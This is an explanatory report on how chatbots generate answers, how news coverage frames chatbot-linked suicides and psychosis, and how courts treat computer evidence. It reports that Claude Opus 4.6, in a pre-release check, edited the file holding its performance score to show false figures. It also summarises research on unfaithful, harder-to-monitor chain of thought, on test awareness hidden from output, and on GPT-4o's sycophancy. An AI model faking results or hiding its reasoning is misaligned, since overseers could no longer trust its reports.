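OpenAI already had a written rule against this behaviour. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has an entire section on avoiding sycophancy (Fortune, 2025). In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company acknowledged that it had designed ChatGPT's default personality to be supportive, and that such qualities "can have unintended side effects".

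### From a message to a reply

The pharmacy's software sends the model Ruth's message as part of a longer text called the context, which also contains the system prompt, the conversation so far and perhaps a web page or some saved notes about her. When people say that a chatbot "remembers" something, they may mean that the information is in the weights, in the context, or in a store outside the model that the software can use. Lin distinguishes these because they have different limits and raise different privacy problems.

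The model calculates every token of its reply from the whole context. Once Ruth has written that she dreads the emergency room, that sentence is part of the input for every token that follows, along with the symptoms she described.

Suppose the reply has reached "The most likely cause is", and only three words, each a single token, can come next. The model gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. To turn the scores into probabilities, the software divides each score by a setting called the temperature, raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the result, and divides each of the three values by their sum. At temperature 1 the values are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the first word's probability is 7.39/11.11, or about 67 percent.

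| Next word | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gastroenteritis | 2 | 67% | 87% |
| appendicitis | 1 | 24% | 12% |
| constipation | 0 | 9% | 2% |

(The last column adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

The software then picks a word at random according to these probabilities. If 100 people sent exactly the same messages at temperature 1, about 24 would see "appendicitis" at this point and about 67 would see "gastroenteritis", whereas Mycin would have given them all the same answer.

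A lower temperature makes the output more predictable, which people could mistake for making it more accurate. Ruth has appendicitis, but lowering the temperature to 0.5 halves her chance of seeing the right word. Another method, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, so Ruth would never see "appendicitis" here. Top-p sampling chooses only among the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of the probability. With a share of 90 percent at temperature 1, it would drop "constipation" and keep the other two.

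The chosen token is added to the context, and the model runs again to produce the next one. If the first choice was "gastroenteritis", the next sentences will probably be about fluids and rest, since text about gastroenteritis usually continues that way. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a chat window hides this process by showing the reply as one finished block. Ruth sees a confident paragraph and cannot tell that another diagnosis had a one-in-four chance of appearing.

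The product wrapper can act before or after the model generates text. It can search the web and add what it finds to the context, send a calculation to another program, or block a reply that a filter flags. These parts can follow fixed rules, as older software does. The filter that Ruth's lawyer wants would be part of the wrapper.

### What a model computes but does not write

Many chatbots now write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. The model produces this text one token at a time, like any other text, and the calculations behind each token can include steps that never appear in writing. The chain of thought can therefore omit part of how the model reached its answer, although it looks like a record of that process.

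Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports experiments that detected such steps in the company's Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers looked for the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word at some later point. They averaged across a thousand prompts to avoid patterns that mattered only in one conversation, according to the full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They could then check which patterns were active while Claude worked on something else.

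In one test, Claude completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the pattern for "spider" was active partway through the calculation. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6", so the hidden step was part of how Claude got the answer. In another test, they told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Claude wrote only the sentence, but the patterns for "nine" and then "seven" became active inside the model.

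The researchers also suppressed these patterns altogether. Claude still wrote fluently and pulled facts from a passage about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step problems fell to nearly zero. Fluent writing is therefore poor evidence that a model has reasoned its way to what it wrote.

A model's account of itself can still be right. When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, the pattern for "soccer" was active before Claude named soccer. When they swapped in the pattern for "rugby", Claude named rugby. The experiments show that written reasoning can leave out steps that affected the answer, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use or how often the reasoning is misleading. If a chatbot in a court exhibit explains why it gave certain advice, the explanation may be accurate, but a juror would need other evidence to know whether it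 is.

Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

One way to study a model's internal activity is to translate it into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method to find cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output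 didn't mention this. Because the training rewards accurate reconstructions and only indirectly encourages truthful descriptions, the researchers checked these cases by other methods.

None of these tools fully explains why a model wrote what it did. Anthropic's method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the company calls it imperfect. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, an outside commentary, finds something significant in the results but warns that they are easy to overinterpret. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Lindsey's team used to aim for one, but in December 2026 Lindsey reported that it now prioritised safety work that could bring benefits within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

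Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, even in very large models. Even if this is right, a lawyer who wanted to know why Ruth's chatbot wrote "gastroenteritis" would still need to work out how a large number of neurons acted together.

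### Representations of emotion

In at least one language model, internal patterns that represent emotions help determine the output. This doesn't fit the stereotype of AI as purely rational that Vijayakumar and colleagues found.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters who felt that emotion. For each emotion, such as desperation, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average across emotions. They then removed some patterns that also appeared in neutral text, which left a distinctive pattern for each emotion.

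They then tested whether these patterns affected what the model did. The model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, such as formatting data into tables or helping someone defraud elderly people, and the researchers used its choices to give each activity a score like a chess player's rating. When they strengthened the "blissful" pattern while the model read about certain activities, the scores of those activities rose by 212 points on average, and strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered them by 303. The emotion patterns also affected how often the model behaved sycophantically.

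Such patterns might respond only to emotional words. A few weeks earlier, Keeman (2026) had complained in *Whether, Not Which* that every study claiming to find emotion circuits in language models used texts with explicit emotion keywords, so the circuits might just be detecting a word like "devastated". Sofroniew and colleagues' stories may well contain such words, but some of their tests do not. In one, a user reports taking a painkiller for back pain, and only the number of milligrams changes, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The emotion patterns' activity changed with the dose, which the detection of emotional words cannot explain. *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, a separate study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used only input texts without emotion words and also reports finding mechanisms of emotional expression.

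Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions" and stress that these do not imply that the model feels anything. They also did not find a lasting mood. The patterns follow whichever emotion is relevant at a given point in the text, so they can change from one sentence to the next. However, the "loving" pattern was active just before the model's reply in all twelve emotional situations they tried, from a baby's first steps to an eviction notice. They think this fits the model's tendency to respond with empathy.

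Even if a juror is right that ChatGPT feels nothing, it doesn't follow that its answers come from pure reason. ChatGPT learned from text by people who were frightened, angry or in love, and some representation of their emotions makes it easier to predict what such people will write next.

### "Just autocomplete"

A person who learns that chatbots predict tokens may go to the other extreme and decide they are "just autocomplete". Lin argues that this slogan is also misleading and counts it among six common misconceptions, each of which contains some truth. Two of the six come in opposite versions.

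| Misconception | What is true in it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete | Pretraining teaches them to predict the next token | Fine-tuning and tools change what the whole system can do |
| Models give the average of the internet | They learn which text is common | Prompts and sampling settings can bring out rare text too |
| Models only memorise | They repeat some passages word for word | Most output recombines many sources |
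| Models remember everything about a user, or nothing | The weights don't change during use | The context and outside storage can hold personal details |
| Fine-tuning is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some filters are separate software | Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, and pretraining was never neutral |
| Models think like humans, or understand nothing | They are competent at many tasks, but their minds are not human | Competence does not show feelings or intentions, and a lack of feelings does not show incompetence |

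Calling a language model autocomplete accurately describes one prediction step but is misleading about the whole system. A model that predicts tokens can write a database query. If the software around the model runs the query and adds the result to the context, the model can use that result in its next prediction. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected a language model to genetics databases in this way. It scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

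Lin's other medical example is closer to Ruth's case. In a 2024 randomised trial, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI first assessed each case separately, and the AI then combined the two assessments. These doctors scored 82 to 85 percent, against 75 percent for those with conventional resources. The results suggest that the software does more than trivial guessing, but that simply giving doctors access to it is not enough.

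Lin's taxonomy sorts errors but doesn't measure how many people make each one. Lin also states flatly that current systems have no conscious experience, while Anthropic's researchers say their results leave the question open.

### Ability and the five claims

People who think of AI as a powerful reasoner are partly right, because AI systems now prove major theorems, including some that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But they are wrong if they infer from this ability that a chatbot's ordinary answers must be accurate and impartial, or that it must have a cool and steady temperament.

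Mathematics suits these systems unusually well because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Developers can let a model produce thousands of failed attempts and keep the one that passes. Lin describes an earlier system of this kind, AlphaEvolve, which combined a language model with an automatic evaluator. On 67 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Lin notes that the method is weaker when there are no clear criteria for a good answer. Nobody checked Ruth's diagnosis before it appeared on her screen, and no program could have checked it the way a computer checks a proof. Even so, the GPT-4 trials suggest that she was not foolish to think a chatbot might know some medicine.

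DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, shows that a capable model need not be impartial. It does well at mathematics and programming, but in the company's own app it refuses political questions or gives the Chinese government's line on subjects such as Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Part of this censorship is in the weights, and part comes from filters that interrupt or overwrite replies. According to Lin, when a question mixes a technical problem with a sensitive one, the model may drop its step-by-step reasoning as soon as the sensitive part appears. Other groups have retrained the model to answer sensitive questions while keeping its ability to reason, so models with the same ability can have quite different political leanings, depending on who trained them last.

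Only some parts of a chatbot strictly follow rules. A filter does what its programmer wrote, apart from bugs. The model, however, works from learned tendencies, and a written rule affects it through training or as more text in the context. OpenAI's rule against sycophancy did not prevent the April 2025 update from making ChatGPT more sycophantic, which is one reason legal disputes over design need to separate the model from the software around it.

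The update is also good evidence that ChatGPT has no fixed temperament, since OpenAI changed its manner and largely changed it back within a week. Someone who used it that weekend could reasonably have described it as gushing, while a user who had given it a terse system prompt might have called it cold.

Motive is the hardest of the five claims to test. Lin says that these systems have no unified intentions. Yet in one of Anthropic's checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file that held the score. The internal pattern for "manipulation" was active as it wrote the false figures. This matters to a jury whether or not Claude wanted anything. Nobody had told the model to fake the result, but a juror who thinks that machines only carry out instructions would look for the person who did.

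## How news reports and commentators describe chatbots after a harm

Most people, including future jurors, first hear about deaths and delusions linked to chatbots from journalists and commentators, who have to explain briefly what kind of thing a chatbot is. Many of them wrote about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Writers covering this and similar cases have described the chatbot as a cold machine, a manipulative person, a text predictor or a tool in the user's hands.

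### Four descriptions

Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, uses HAL 9000, the obvious comparison for a cold machine, to describe OpenAI rather than its chatbot. In a column on the suits against the company, which readers were discussing by 1 September 2025, he writes that it "can sound as responsive as HAL 9000" when people confront it with mistakes. He had a personal grievance, since ChatGPT had invented an accusation of sexual assault against him and OpenAI never contacted him about it.

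The company's coldness does little to support Turley's case for holding it liable, since an unfriendly company may have tested its product carefully. His legal argument is instead that chatbots are "virtual employees" and that people can sue a company when its staff give negligent advice. That liability usually depends on an employee having been careless, however, and it is unclear whether software can be careless. Turley addresses this by pointing to the company's own conduct, arguing that training an AI agent poorly "sounds like a conventional tort".

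One of his readers described ChatGPT itself as a cold machine. The reader wrote that a machine "OBVIOUSLY doesn't understand death nor harm" and called ChatGPT flawed like the Ford Pinto, a car infamous for catching fire in rear-end collisions. The reader was also blaming the maker. But if failing to understand death were a defect, every chatbot would be defective, so a lawyer would still have to name a safer design.

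Other writers compare the chatbot to a manipulative person. In a September 2025 column in the Taipei Times, Parmy Olson wrote that ChatGPT's apparently empathetic replies to Raine were "textbook tactics" that encourage secrecy and isolate users from those closest to them, much as in an abusive relationship. Olson finds the reason for this behavior "in its programming" and blames OpenAI for design choices such as a memory of earlier conversations and open-ended questions that keep people talking. If Olson has the facts right, the company is responsible because of those choices, and the comparison with an abuser mainly explains why the replies were dangerous. Strictly speaking, "programming" describes the memory feature but not the replies.

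A news report can make the chatbot itself sound like the culprit. Burg (2026) opened *Lawsuits Allege AI Chatbots to Blame for User Suicides, Psychosis*, published on 20 April 2026, by noting that a person who leads someone to suicide could face felony charges, and then asked, "But what if it's an AI chatbot that's responsible?" Turley makes a similar comparison with Michelle Carter, whom a court convicted of involuntary manslaughter in 2017 for urging a friend to kill himself. One reader objected that software has no mind and so cannot have the guilty mind that criminal law requires. Another correctly replied that Turley was writing about negligence, which doesn't require one. The comparison can show that a decent person would not have written such a message, but a court also has to decide whether the company did something wrong that led to the message.

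In the third description, the chatbot has no mind. In their newsletter post *Are We Supposed to Celebrate Lethal Technology?* (2 September 2025), Muldowney and Bender call a chatbot a "synthetic text extruding machine" that "cannot have empathy". They hold OpenAI fully responsible for its product. They also object to the company's remark that the world is adapting to this new technology, because the remark makes design choices sound like a natural event.

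A reader commenting on Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* started from almost the same description and reached the opposite conclusion. The reader argued that a language model just puts out one word after another, so blaming it for a suicide is like blaming a coin that a person in despair decides to flip. Nobody would sue the US Mint for making the coin. Both writers can be right that the software is not to blame, but whether its maker is to blame depends on how much the maker controlled. The coin comparison is weak on this point because a coin has the same odds whoever flips it, while a chatbot's reply depends on what the user wrote and on training that the company chose.

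*The case for treating adults as adults*, an undated essay from the free-speech group FIRE (the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression), calls AI an "expressive tool", like the printing press. It argues that a person decides what to ask and which responses to keep, which puts most of the responsibility on the user. But people also sue over defective tools. One of Turley's readers also called ChatGPT a tool, but said it was "textbook product liability" because Raine had used it as its creators intended.

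FIRE's argument therefore also depends on two claims, that a chatbot's output is protected speech and that adults can judge it for themselves. The first claim is unsettled. Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* reports that Judge Conway was "not prepared" to hold that such output is speech in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI. The second claim doesn't apply to Raine or Garcia's son, who were both minors. It is also less convincing when the user chose the question but could not have expected the answer.

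An experiment suggests that people notice this difference. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78.4 and the user's at 45. They weren't asked to rate the company that made the AI, so they may have given the AI some of the blame they would otherwise have given the company.

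### How common the descriptions are

These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common each description is. To find that out, researchers would have to collect articles systematically and code them all by the same rules. Nobody seems to have done this for the four descriptions in coverage of chatbot harms, but several studies have analysed AI news more generally.

Lin cites some of them as evidence that coverage since ChatGPT's launch has shifted towards danger and towards human-like descriptions of AI. The evidence is stronger for the shift towards danger. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, analysed 49,120 sentences about AI from 5,846 articles on popular free news sites, covering six months on either side of the launch in November 2022. The share of articles with language about danger or risk rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent,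 but the share of sentences that gave AI a human role, such as speaking or believing, fell from 3.22 to 2.33 percent. Because coverage grew so much, the number of these sentences still rose from 190 to 1,011, so an ordinary reader would have come across them more often.

A passing fashion probably caused part of the fall in the share. More than a fifth of the earlier sentences came from stories about pictures of ageing celebrities, such as "Here's what AI thinks she'll look like at 50". Human-like wording is also hard to code consistently. The study's two coders, one trained in computer science and the other in social science, agreed on only 60 to 65 percent of the sentences.

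*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) looked more specifically for descriptions of a mind. It covered 18,032 articles from 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024, of which 1,631 were mainly about language models. Of these, 45.5 percent presented the model as an agent that does things, but only 8.8 percent explicitly described it as having mental abilities such as thinking, and Nguyen and Wischnewski detected none that described it as having feelings. The lack of feelings in these descriptions fits the belief that AI is unfeeling. However, most of the chatbot lawsuits came after this period, and reporters have since had many transcripts to quote in which the chatbot sounds sympathetic.

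Nguyen and Wischnewski also found that journalists describe chatbots in human terms for different purposes. Some repeat a company's promotional language, while others call chatbots "bullshitters". *AnthroScore* (2024) found that news headlines describe AI in human terms more than research abstracts do, even when the comparison included only papers that the news had cited.

Two other studies examine blame and tone in news about AI, but neither is about chatbot deaths. Lee and Park, in *Framing Generative AI*, found that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal attributed responsibility for ethical problems to society more often than to individuals. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news about AI emphasises caution more than innovation or collaboration.

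*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) is the one analysis that deals with chatbot harms. It covers 71 articles, published between September 2025 and January 2026, about 36 cases of suicide, psychosis or another crisis after chatbot use. Of the 61 articles that could be coded for the main cause, 45 attributed the harm to the AI's behaviour and 8 to the company or its design choices.

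A reporter who writes that a chatbot encouraged a teenager is describing its behaviour, and readers may take that as a reason to blame whoever trained it. The 45 articles therefore did not necessarily blame the machine and excuse the company. Of the 60 articles coded for whether they called for regulation, 51 did.

The study also recorded how articles portrayed the chatbot's relationship with the user. It was a companion or friend in 39 articles, a romantic or sexual partner in 12, and an authority or guide in only 4. In this coverage, users seem to have treated the chatbot as a person much more often than as a logical machine. But the articles came mainly from the top Google News results, and a famous case could be counted several times.

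### Suicide and the search for a single cause

Reporters were fairly careful with their verbs. Chung and colleagues found that 33 of the 61 articles used "alleged" for the link between the chatbot and the harm, and only 5 used "caused". But 4 of the 71 explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation, and more than half gave no clear information about the person's history of mental illness. A reader could easily conclude that the chatbot was the only possible cause.

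Techdirt's article argues that nobody knows enough about suicide to say that a chatbot caused one. Psychiatrists often fail to predict suicide even in patients they are treating, and according to one review of the research, about half of those who died had denied any suicidal intent in the week or month before. Blaming a chatbot for a death implies that the person's despair would have lifted without it, and according to the article, there is no evidence for that. The article does accept that a chatbot can make a crisis worse.

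This is a good argument against a headline that names one cause, but a weaker one against a lawsuit. Even if nobody could have predicted a death, investigators may be able to work out afterwards what contributed to it, especially if they have the transcripts. And under California's substantial-factor test, a company can be liable even if illness or trouble at home also contributed.

A Techdirt reader replied that we can't really know whether an AI caused a suicide, but we can know whether the company took reasonable steps to prevent it. This goes too far, because the families still have to prove causation, which the uncertainty Techdirt describes will make difficult.

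Freethink compares Garcia's case to earlier suits over songs, a video game and a television series. Those suits generally failed because courts treated the works as protected speech and because it was hard to prove that they had caused a suicide. Freethink also accuses the media of selective quotation. One widely reported reply to Garcia's son looks like encouragement, but the message goes on, "Don't even consider that!" Freethink still accepts that a lawyer could argue that failing to alert anyone was negligent. The comparison with songs is imperfect because a chatbot, unlike a song, responds to what a particular person has just told it.

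Freethink defends the chatbot by suggesting what "the AI was trying to say". Human-like wording can therefore be used to defend a company as well as to blame it, because a chatbot that sounds like a well-meaning friend is easier to excuse.

The most common label in coverage of delusions, "AI psychosis", has a similar problem. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that it lumps together conditions that psychiatrists usually keep apart and risks making some fairly ordinary beliefs sound like illness. The variant "AI-induced psychosis" also presents AI as the cause before anyone has looked at the person's history.

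### Whether wording changes blame

Some critics think that the grammar of a news report affects whom readers blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that talk of what "the AI decided" could shift responsibility away from the organisations that design and deploy AI. Wording can change how people judge a person. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an older experiment in which people read about a fire at a dinner table. They blamed a woman more, and held her liable for more money, when the text said "she toppled the candle" rather than "the candle toppled".

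In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500 and said that it was "not the product of a human mind". But a Paris art collective had selected, printed and marketed it, apparently using code that a 19-year-old artist had put online. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020), an early test with AI, gave participants a story about similar art that described the AI either as an artist's tool or as an artist.

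When the AI sounded like an artist, participants held it and the technologist who created the learning algorithm more responsible, and the human artist who used it less responsible. They divided prize money and fines in much the same way. If people judged chatbots like this, describing ChatGPT as an agent would make the user seem less responsible and OpenAI more responsible, which is the opposite of what the critics fear. However, the result may not carry over, because a grieving family is in a very different position from an artist selling a picture.

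Petersen and Almor's own experiment more closely resembles the chatbot lawsuits. In it, 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose home cure for a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. One version said Dr. A.I. "made an error", and the other described it as an instrument the company had designed. The students rated each party's responsibility separately, from 1 to 100.

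| Party | Average with agent wording | Average with instrument wording |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The averages hardly differ, but Petersen and Almor used a statistical model that accounted for participants' experience with AI and report that agent wording lowered the company's responsibility. The evidence is weak because the company's average was slightly higher with that wording. If a model lets the effect of wording vary with experience, its main figure for wording applies only to people at one level of experience, not to the whole group.

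They also found that students with little experience of AI held Dr. A.I. more responsible when the text described it as an agent, while more experienced students did not. Neither the wording nor the students' experience detectably changed how much they blamed the patients. For Ruth, the blame placed on the patient would matter most, because her compensation depends on her share of the fault.

People's existing beliefs about AI may matter more than a reporter's choice of verb. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports three studies in which people who perceived a mind in an AI were more likely to blame it for wrongdoing.

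The largest recent test, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), analysed responses from 815 Americans who each read several pages about AI. Four groups read about language models or recommendation systems, described in either human-like or plainer terms, and a fifth read warnings of catastrophe. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by their responsibility for various harms.

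The researchers calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the results than another. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured human-like wording having little or no effect on the ranking of any of the three parties. For the texts about language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on the developer's ranking but was inconclusive for the user and the AI.

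People who read the warnings of catastrophe became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, which Hou and colleagues take as a sign that their method can detect a change in opinion. But the warnings did not change how people ranked the user or the developer, so the experiment did not show that its measure of blame was sensitive enough to detect a change. A ranking of three parties would also miss a juror who raised a company's share of the fault from 60 to 70 percent, which could be worth a great deal of money to a family.

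Hou and colleagues add that small effects might build up with repeated exposure. Jurors could spend weeks hearing one lawyer say that ChatGPT told a boy to hide things from his mother and another say that the boy used ChatGPT.

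## When people may rely on a computer's answer

Jurors' faith in computers could help Ruth, who trusted one, but it can also hurt people whose accounts contradict a computer's output, as it did hundreds of people who ran British post offices.

### The Horizon prosecutions

Subpostmasters run local branches for the Post Office under contract. From the late 1990s they kept their accounts on a computer system called Horizon, and when it showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted. Mayer Brown's *Technology in Disputes* (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous eleven years. Either subpostmasters had become far more dishonest or the new system was faulty, and for years the courts accepted the first explanation.

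The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in the Yorkshire town of Bridlington, for about £26,000. He had repeatedly called the helpline about shortfalls he couldn't explain, and he defended himself at trial because he couldn't afford a lawyer. In 2007 a High Court judge found that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had been working properly, and therefore that the losses were real and Castleton or his assistants had caused them. Legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him. In December 2019 another High Court judge found that Horizon had contained bugs that could produce false shortfalls, and in May 2024 Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions by statute.

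English law made Horizon's output easy to use in court. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly, as the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* explains. After Parliament repealed that section, courts fell back on a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly "unless there is evidence to the contrary", as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes it. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that anyone without access to the system is unlikely to have such evidence. Subpostmasters could see their own screens and tills, while the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, had the records of Horizon's faults.

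It is harder to say how many convictions the presumption caused. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known case in which anyone quoted it against a subpostmaster. In Castleton's case, the judge put the burden of proof on him because he had signed the branch accounts. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the government blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and maintains that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. These are good reasons not to treat the presumption as the whole explanation, but a rule can have an effect without anyone quoting it. Prosecutors have less reason to look for a system's faults if they don't have to prove that it works. Defendants who can't prove that it failed also have more reason to plead guilty.

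### Reform in England

From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice took evidence on whether the presumption should change. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69, as Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. By 10 March she had replaced this with a more flexible amendment. It would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

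The ministry had warned that making prosecutors prove that every device worked could slow down cases. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, replied that France, Germany and India all have stricter requirements for computer evidence and their criminal courts still function. After meeting the justice minister, he expected a change through the Criminal Procedure Rules. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, so the presumption remained in place.

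According to Hansard, the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron called the expected rule change a "quick fix" and wanted a fuller review because AI systems now routinely produce plausible falsehoods. The presumption fits such systems badly, because proof that a chatbot was "operating correctly" is very weak evidence that its answer was true. Horizon was malfunctioning when it showed false shortfalls, but a language model can be working exactly as its makers intended when it outputs "gastroenteritis" for a patient with appendicitis.

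### Rule 707 in the United States

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires experts in American federal courts to show that their opinions rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, whether or not they use AI. The difficulty arises when nobody calls an expert. In an abstract included in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

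The proposed Rule 707 would apply the expert standard to "machine-generated" evidence. It was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Many commenters also thought the term "machine-generated" covered too much.

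In its May report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) set out a new draft limited to artificial intelligence. Anyone offering AI output as evidence would normally need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, other proof might be enough, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. An explanatory note suggests that judges consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable "simply because it was produced by a machine", evidently because the committee thinks some jurors might.

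But it did not put this draft forward, and in June the committee above it agreed to further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A symposium on whether the rule is needed was due in October 2026, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was by then more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, so the rule may never take effect.

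Rule 707 would probably make little difference to most suits over chatbot harms, because it concerns AI output that a party wants the jury to believe. Ruth's lawyer would show the jury her chat to prove what the chatbot told her, and would insist that what it told her was false. The rule could matter if the pharmacy chain ran Ruth's messages through another AI system and offered the result as proof that she would have stayed at home anyway.

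### Radiologists who disagree with an AI

Jurors may side with a machine's answer even when no rule tells them to. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 people a short account of a lawsuit and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. About half read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and the rest about one who had missed lung cancer. In some versions the radiologist worked without AI, and in others an AI system had examined the same scan and either flagged the problem or missed it too.

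| What the AI did | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist missed the same problem in every version of each case. When the AI had flagged it, the share of participants who sided with the patient was 17 percentage points higher than without AI in the brain-bleed case and 14 points higher in the cancer case. When the AI had missed it too, the radiologist gained little protection. The share was only slightly lower than without AI, and the difference could easily be chance.

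These results alone don't show that participants presumed the AI to be accurate. The flag was correct, and a reader who knows the patient had a brain bleed can easily think the radiologist should have heeded it. A correct warning from a human colleague might have had the same effect, but the experiment didn't include one.

Better evidence comes from versions in which participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. When they read that half of its flags were false alarms, the share siding with the patient in the brain-bleed case fell from 73 to 49 percent. Many people had apparently assumed that the flags were more reliable than they were. But in the cancer case the share fell only from 79 to 73 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Perhaps participants thought that even an unreliable warning of cancer deserved a second look.

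The way a radiologist works with the AI also seems to matter. In a later experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, about 75 percent of mock jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available. The share was 53 percent when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the result. The error was the same in both cases, but the radiologist who read the scan twice could show some independent judgment.

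In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose, after which the patient came to harm. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting advice to give the standard dose, but doctors gained no similar benefit from rejecting advice to give an unusual one. Participants' deference to the AI had a limit, because they also gave weight to ordinary medical practice.

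These experiments all used brief written cases, without lawyers, expert witnesses or a jury that had to agree. They also concern professionals, from whom people may expect more than from a patient like Ruth. Still, they are among the few studies that measure legal judgment directly, and they support the idea that an AI's answer can become the standard by which people judge a human.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

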